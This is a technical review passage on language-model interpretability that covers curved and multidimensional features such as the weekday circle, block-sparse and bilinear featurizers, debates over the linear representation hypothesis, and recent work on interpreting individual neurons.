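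In Llama, they compared five similarity measures on the top three elements for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the concepts well, as did a simpler measure of how often one element fires when another does, but similarity of direction did not. With only nine elements, this test can show that direction is an unreliable guide to which elements belong together, but it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

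When the researchers ran the method on a whole autoencoder without labels, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They describe regrouping as a workaround, because elements that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

### A reading of earlier failures

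The group argues that curved concepts could explain three known problems with sparse autoencoders:

- Autoencoders trained on the same data learn different elements, possibly because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve.
- Steering with a single element often works badly, possibly because a push along one local direction moves the activation off the curve.
- Automatic descriptions of elements are often poor, possibly because an element that covers a fragment of a shape makes sense only as part of its group.

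They tested only the explanation of unstable elements. The elements' directions matched poorly between autoencoders of different designs, as did their strengths on random text. However, the autoencoders agreed closely on the points of a particular shape, which supports the idea that different dictionaries describe the same geometry. The researchers did not test whether steering with a whole group of elements works better than steering with one, or whether groups are easier to describe.

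Some failures also arise when every concept is a single direction. Suppose that "animal" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and that "bird" adds (0, 0, 1), so an activation for a bird is (2, 0, 1). Rebuilding it from the two directions takes two active elements with a total strength of 3, while a single element pointing along (2, 0, 1) needs a strength of only 2.24. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for an element that merges the parent concept into the child, and the "animal" element is then inactive on birds. This problem is called feature absorption.

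### Whether tiling crowds out rare concepts

An autoencoder that uses elements to represent a common curve has fewer left for rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues modelled this trade-off by assuming that the *i*-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept falls as n^−β when the autoencoder gives it *n* elements. When β is small, extra elements keep reducing the loss on a curve even after it has many.

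If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million elements found 3 million concepts.

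This tiling may not happen in practice. When the points on the artificial shapes varied in distance from the centre, as strong and weak instances of a concept do, the loss stopped improving at about 2*d* elements for a shape in *d* dimensions, or four for a circle. This is probably because the tested autoencoders switch each element on at a fixed cut-off. On a circle of radius 1, a cut-off of 0.97 limits an element to points within 14 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, the same cut-off lets in points within 61 degrees, so the element no longer covers a narrow tile. Designs that keep the strongest few elements compare elements with each other, so varying intensity may not stop them from tiling.

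Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Twenty-four elements spaced evenly around a circle would each have a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 elements had a higher cosine than that with another element. In the one they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each such element never fired, so these pairs were not tiling anything. They leave open whether real autoencoders miss many concepts because of tiling, since they do not know α or β for real activations.

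### Dictionaries made of blocks

A dictionary can also start with groups of elements instead of regrouping them afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, in which each unit is a block of a few directions. The strengths along these directions can be positive or negative, and the featurizer keeps only the few blocks whose strengths form the longest vectors. For example, a weekday block would give Tuesday the coordinates (0.62, 0.78). The vector's length, 1, would indicate that a weekday is present, and its angle would identify the day.

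Blocks also take fewer bits to describe. Specifying which 4 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 35 bits, while specifying which 12 of 3,000 elements are active takes about 110. For the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest total description of the activations, including the strengths and the remaining error. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, individual neurons and dictionary elements respond to curves at particular orientations, but a single block responded to all orientations and represented them in a loop.

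On artificial data made by summing shapes, the block that best matched each shape recovered 93% to 97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a smaller advantage in an independent test, which used data generated from 64 straight and 64 curved features. The features occurred independently in one version of the data, while some tended to occur together in the other. The table gives the average share of variance recovered (R²).

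| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, single elements | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same autoencoder, elements regrouped (best method) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of the difference, but it works less well when concepts occur together, as they do in real text. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried regrouping on real vision models, with methods including Ising-style couplings, "without great success".

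Blocks have a similar problem. Some curved features were split across two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as features. A selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

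*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used labelled objects in images to steer each object towards one block. For object categories left out of this guidance, one block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for a block-sparse featurizer trained with the same labels but without GGF's starting point and adaptive weighting. The gain is modest, and the method needs labels for at least some of the concepts.

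### Curved units and step-by-step encoders

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the formula for a unit's strength. An ordinary element computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A bilinear unit computes a weighted sum of their products:

z = xᵀWx

If the matrix W adds the squares of the two weekday coordinates, Tuesday gives 0.62² + 0.78² ≈ 1, and so does every other day. One unit can therefore detect the whole circle. A researcher can then find the day by projecting the activation onto the two directions in W. Detecting a circle this way takes a matrix of rank 2, built from two directions, and detecting a sphere takes rank 3.

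Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders on small language models. These autoencoders rebuild all the pairwise products of an activation's coordinates instead of the activation itself, so they cannot tell an activation from its exact opposite, which has the same products. Composite units, which combine a few directions, rebuilt the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 better than units limited to one direction. Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty agreed on 15% to 50% of their individual units, but on more than 90% of the space that the units described together. This fits the explanation that Bhalla and colleagues give for unstable elements, though agreement about the whole space is a weaker result than agreement about each shape. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a unit changes the model's behaviour.

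Hierarchies need a different remedy because the problem with them is absorption. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the best-matching element, subtracts it and repeats, as the onion probe does with symbols. For the bird at (2, 0, 1), it picks "animal" at strength 2, subtracts it to leave (0, 0, 1), and then picks the bird direction.

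Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard designs merged children with their parents. A third, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but made siblings look opposed to each other. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the resemblance between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar. It also rebuilt the activations of four vision models more accurately with the same number of active elements. Its elements are still single directions, so it has no special way to represent a circle as one unit. Costa and colleagues warn that it may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts.

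### How common such concepts are

Engels and colleagues found only a handful of clearly irreducible features, though grouping elements by direction may have missed others. Results from later methods suggest that units with several dimensions are common. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found that five dimensions or fewer describe most composite units well. Many of these units are close to one-dimensional, while a long tail needs more than five dimensions. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16.

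These figures partly reflect a limit that the researchers chose. Dooms and colleagues limited the composite units to an average of about 16 directions each, out of 16,384. When they removed this limit, most units used nearly all the available dimensions.

A unit with several dimensions may also contain several unrelated concepts. Dooms and colleagues often found separate directions in one unit, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held up to three unrelated straight features. Such units would be reducible, however many dimensions they have. Counting the concepts that need several dimensions would require testing every unit for irreducibility, and the dimension counts for Qwen 3.5 and DINOv3 do not include such a test.

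## Whether these cases refute the linear representation hypothesis

Whether the weekday circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on which of the two claims we call by that name, and on whether a circle is one feature or several one-dimensional features in the same plane.

### Features that add and scale

In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah defended additivity, which he divided into "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". Neither limits the number of dimensions a feature can have. Olah admitted that the team never published the appendix on multidimensional features that it had promised in the 2022 paper.

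His definition still rules out some shapes, because each value of a feature needs its own ray from the origin or another fixed centre. If a network stores a temperature *t* at the point (t, 0), a mention of 20 degrees at double strength is at (40, 0), the same point as an ordinary mention of 40 degrees. If the network instead stores *t* at (t, 1), the two mentions are at (40, 2) and (40, 1), and dividing the first coordinate by the second gives the right temperature for each.

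The weekday representations fit this requirement. In GPT-2 the loop widens as the feature gets stronger, and in Llama 3.1 8B the activation moves inwards along one day's radius as the day becomes less certain. In the recurrent networks, shortening a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a later position instead of weakening it, so they do not fit. By Olah's definition, the weekday circle is therefore consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, but the recurrent networks' magnitude code is a counterexample.

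Division is not a linear operation, so a feature can satisfy both properties even if no linear probe can recover its value at every strength. Olah considered adding a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. He was unsure how to state this requirement for multidimensional features and whether it belonged in the definition.

He also argued that much of the older evidence for the hypothesis didn't test whether concepts are one-dimensional. A probe for "Tuesday" tests for one value chosen in advance, and that value has a direction even if the weekdays as a whole need a plane. Successful probes and steering vectors, including the Othello probes, therefore support the hypothesis's claims about addition and scaling, but they can't show that a concept has only one dimension.

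Engels and colleagues have narrowed their claim, changing their paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their search for circles also assumes that features combine by addition, since a sparse autoencoder can only reconstruct activations as sums. Although the search was not guaranteed to find circles, it could not have found a feature that doesn't combine by addition.

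### A test based on mechanisms

Smith's distinction between the weak and strong versions of the hypothesis sets a different standard for refutation. Replying to a reader of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith defined a feature, in this context, as a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. The strong hypothesis then implies that researchers can usefully break any mechanism down into such directions, so a mechanism that is hard to describe that way would be evidence against it.

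A striking plot alone does not meet this standard. The month circle in Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly weak counterexample, because the model adds months in base 10 and uses the circle only for the input and output. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better one, because a single rotation describes what the model's boundary heads do, while describing them by single directions takes a long list of interactions. That list is still a decomposition, though, and how long it can get before it stops being useful is a matter of judgement.

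Another question in the same discussion was whether the MLPs in a transformer are an obvious counterexample. Their non-linearity alone doesn't make them one, because a standard MLP neuron reads along one direction, applies a non-linear function and writes along another, so it can still be described in terms of directions.

Smith expected that defenders could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and called this a common move. Olah's definition is broader than the one in Smith's strong hypothesis, but it isn't vague, because it excludes the magnitude code and a temperature scale that runs through the origin. Olah's definition does not rescue the strong hypothesis, which is about directions.

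### Seven detectors for seven days

A defender of one-dimensional features can reply that the weekday plane contains seven of them. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days. A detector along that direction with a cut-off at 0.81 therefore responds only to Monday, and six similar detectors identify the other days. Each activation in the plane is one of seven vectors multiplied by a strength, which is the sparse sum that the one-dimensional hypothesis describes. Rarely active features in the toy networks by Elhage and colleagues also formed regular polygons, although those features were separate by design. We therefore cannot tell from the polygon whether a network has one feature with seven values or seven features.

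The same method works for any number of points on a circle, since a straight line can always separate any one of them from the others. Anthropic's note goes further and describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features.

But the detectors can fail when strengths vary. Tuesday at 1.4 times its usual strength has a reading of 0.87 along Monday's direction, which sets off the Monday detector. A fixed cut-off works for weekdays only if the strongest instance is less than 1.6 times as strong as the weakest. For twelve months the limit is 1.15 times, and for 365 dates the strengths could differ by only about 0.015%. Comparing the seven readings and taking the largest avoids this problem, but then no detector works on its own.

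They also fail if two days are active at once. The sum of Monday and Thursday is (0.10, 0.43), whose projection is 0.10 onto each of those two days' directions and 0.40 onto Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Seven directions can share a plane because a token that names a weekday names only one.

Even when the detectors work, three facts about the circle are missing from the list:

- **The shared plane.** Seven detectors could just as well point in seven perpendicular directions. Nothing in the list explains why a researcher can remove or overwrite all seven days by editing two dimensions.
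- **The order of the days.** If Tuesday and Thursday swapped places, seven detectors would still identify every day. But no single rotation would then turn each day into the next.
- **The values in between.** Seven detectors give no meaning to a point halfway between two corners.

How much these omissions matter depends on how the model uses the omitted structure. The order of the weekdays may be only a by-product of word statistics, but the character-count mechanism depends on order, because a boundary head's rotation has to shift every count by about the same number of characters.

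Olah proposed testing how a model represents intermediate values. If it placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one continuous feature instead of a group of one-dimensional ones. The weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B seems to fail this test, since Gupta and colleagues found that the model represents the time of day in a different subspace. By Olah's criterion, the reply that these representations are groups of one-dimensional features is stronger for weekdays, the best-known case, than for character counts, where neighbouring values overlap.

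*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, under certain conditions, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both its size and the number of features it uses per text must use at least twice as many features for some text. This theorem doesn't settle whether the seven directions are the right units, because it requires the features to occur in every combination, and the days of the week don't occur that way.

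The weekdays show what goes wrong without this condition. One dictionary has an element for each of the seven days. A smaller one, with three elements at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can rebuild all seven days with at most two active at once. For a text with a weekday and three unrelated features, the first dictionary uses four elements and the second at most five, which is far less than double. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

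### Information in the placement of features

Jake Mendel's argument in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, begins with the fact that the days of the week are in order. ("SAE" stands for sparse autoencoder.) Mendel asks what it would take to explain an activation space to someone well enough that they could build one that works equally well. Under the superposition hypothesis, one could list perhaps 100 million features, describe each in words, and say that every activation is a sum of the relevant vectors. The other person could then place the vectors anywhere, as long as they were nearly perpendicular to one another.

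Mendel argues that the model would be less able to use the copy, because the positions of the vectors carry information. Handing over the autoencoder's weights, which give every position, would not help, since nobody understands what information they contain. Mendel therefore considers the order of the weekdays on the circle a more important finding than their resemblance to each other or their shared subspace.

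He suspects that such structure is widespread and that researchers found the circles first because they were easy to see. A circle fits on a two-dimensional plot, and earlier work on modular addition had led researchers to look for one. His other evidence is less specific. Two-dimensional maps of dictionary elements show related concepts arranged in rich patterns, and when a larger dictionary splits one element into several, the positions of the new elements are closely related to their meanings.

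Mendel considered a more careful version of the superposition account, in which the correlations between features determine everything important about their positions, but he thought it could not explain the order of the weekdays. Karkada and colleagues have since shown that in word embeddings, a table of how often words occur together is enough to produce the month circle in calendar order. Correlations may therefore explain more about where features are placed than Mendel expected. He also doubted whether a very large table of correlations counts as an understanding, and the work on months resolves that doubt only where the table has a simple symmetry.

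The network that learned compass directions between cities is better evidence for his view, because its training task, rather than correlations in its data, must have determined how it arranged the cities.

### Shapes and distances as the basic units

If positions carry meaning, directions may be only a by-product. Mendel illustrates this with an imaginary space in which every sentence on the internet is a point and the distance between two points equals the difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An algorithm that looks for clusters would find "blue" and "boats", but only because the space is organised by meaning, not because the clusters are its building blocks.

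Training a sparse autoencoder resembles clustering, so its success, like that of clustering, might be a side effect of some other structure. On this view, the distances between activations would be fundamental, and dictionary elements would be convenient reference points.

The cases offer some support for the view that distance is basic. Distances along curves match differences between dates, and autoencoders with different elements cover the same shape. Steering along a curve also disturbs a model's output less than steering straight across. But a plane of two-dimensional features with a curve inside it has the same distances, so none of this requires distance to be basic. The gaps between weekdays are a further reason for caution, because a point there can lie at a definite distance from Monday and Tuesday and still represent nothing.

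Mendel concedes that activation spaces are not really semantic spaces and that a model probably uses only part of the structure in its data. He also says that a rival theory must explain why autoencoders work, and that this becomes harder as autoencoders improve. He considers three outcomes possible: a separate explanation for every shape, an addition to the superposition theory, or a replacement for it. He gives a replacement quite a high probability.

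### How many dimensions linear features need

Garg and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask what the one-dimensional hypothesis would allow if it were true. Their paper, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, also proves that the k² log m dimensions that suffice for linear probes are close to the minimum. With *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once, linear probes always need a number of dimensions at least proportional to

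(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

The upper bound for linear probes comes from choosing the feature vectors at random. If no two of them have a cosine above ε/*k*, *k* active features add an error of at most ε to any reading. By the formula in the proof, about 2,000 dimensions are enough to read a million features with an error below 0.5 if three are active at once, and about 23,000 if ten are.

These numbers cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Random interference mostly cancels, so in 2,048 dimensions, 100 active features of strength 1 would typically disturb a reading by about 0.22.

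The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible arrangement of the vectors. The proof uses a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the response of probe *i* to feature *j*. If the probes work well, the entries are close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. But the table comes from vectors with only *d* coordinates, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most *d*. Noga Alon had shown that a table with ones on the diagonal and small values elsewhere must have a high rank. So if *d* is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

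Turán's theorem, a classic result about networks of points and links, then implies that some probe picks up interference from 2*k* other features. At least *k* of them shift its reading in the same direction, and when those *k* are active together the error exceeds ε. The bound also holds for features that are simply present or absent, even if each probe has a cut-off, so it applies to a single layer of neurons.

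The claim that linear probes can read a network's features is stronger than the claim that the network stores them as sparse sums, and the stronger claim is usually the one that makes the hypothesis useful in practice.

Garg and colleagues also show that a perfectly linear code need not have the familiar geometry, in which features are nearly perpendicular to each other and each shares a direction with its probe. Their construction adds the same long vector to every feature vector and a second long vector to every probe. In one version, any two features have almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, with a cosine of about 0.1. Every probe still works, because it only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors. The familiar geometry does follow if all the vectors have a length close to 1.

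Finding that unrelated features are not at right angles is therefore no evidence against linear representation. The construction also supports Mendel's argument, because the linear hypothesis can hold exactly and still leave the positions of the features largely undetermined.

The bounds are of little help in understanding circles, because every feature in the theory is a single number. A weekday would have to enter as seven features or as two coordinates, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other. The room for so many one-dimensional features removes one reason for doubting the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether a trained network stores its concepts that way. The evidence on that question comes from the experiments on weekdays and counts.

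Garg and colleagues say the alternative hypotheses proposed by Engels, Csordás, Kantamneni and their coauthors still need a formal treatment. They also leave open the question of when linear probes can read a representation that is not itself linear.

### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether superposition explains as much as researchers had thought. Most earlier researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because one neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do.

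In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that neurons take on related concepts, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts together. The best-known example of that view was a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape that both have in common.

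Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes at length from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Mowshowitz points out that the often-repeated comparison with 2023, when Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, is not like for like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the new figure for GPT-2 XL as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

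Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose. The objection matters for the 90% figure because a broad enough description can cover almost any two inputs. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses it by also testing whether descriptions of neurons predict when the neurons fire.

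In their Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the model's activations. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking program and to questions about the fourth Gospel because it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

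None of these percentages measures how many dimensions a concept has. But there is a limit to how one neuron can change an activation. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Part 2*, an MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the strength of its response, so it can move an activation only along a single line. Turning Monday into Tuesday on the weekday circle means adding (−0.38, 0.78), and turning Tuesday into Wednesday means adding (−0.85, 0.19). These vectors point in different directions, so no single neuron can add both. A network that moves points around a circle with its MLPs therefore needs several neurons, each of which may have a clear meaning of its own.

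Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron that is understandable on its own can thus belong to a larger pattern that examining neurons one at a time would miss. Nanda's other worry, reported in the Hindustan Times article, is similarly that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

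Goodfire does not treat neurons as a replacement for multidimensional features. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a "rabbit" feature in a vision model that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He expects researchers to use something like block-sparse featurizers for the activations that pass between layers. He does not expect them to need the same tool for MLPs, which he considers fairly sparse and tractable already, and he thinks attention would need a third method that breaks down the model's weights.
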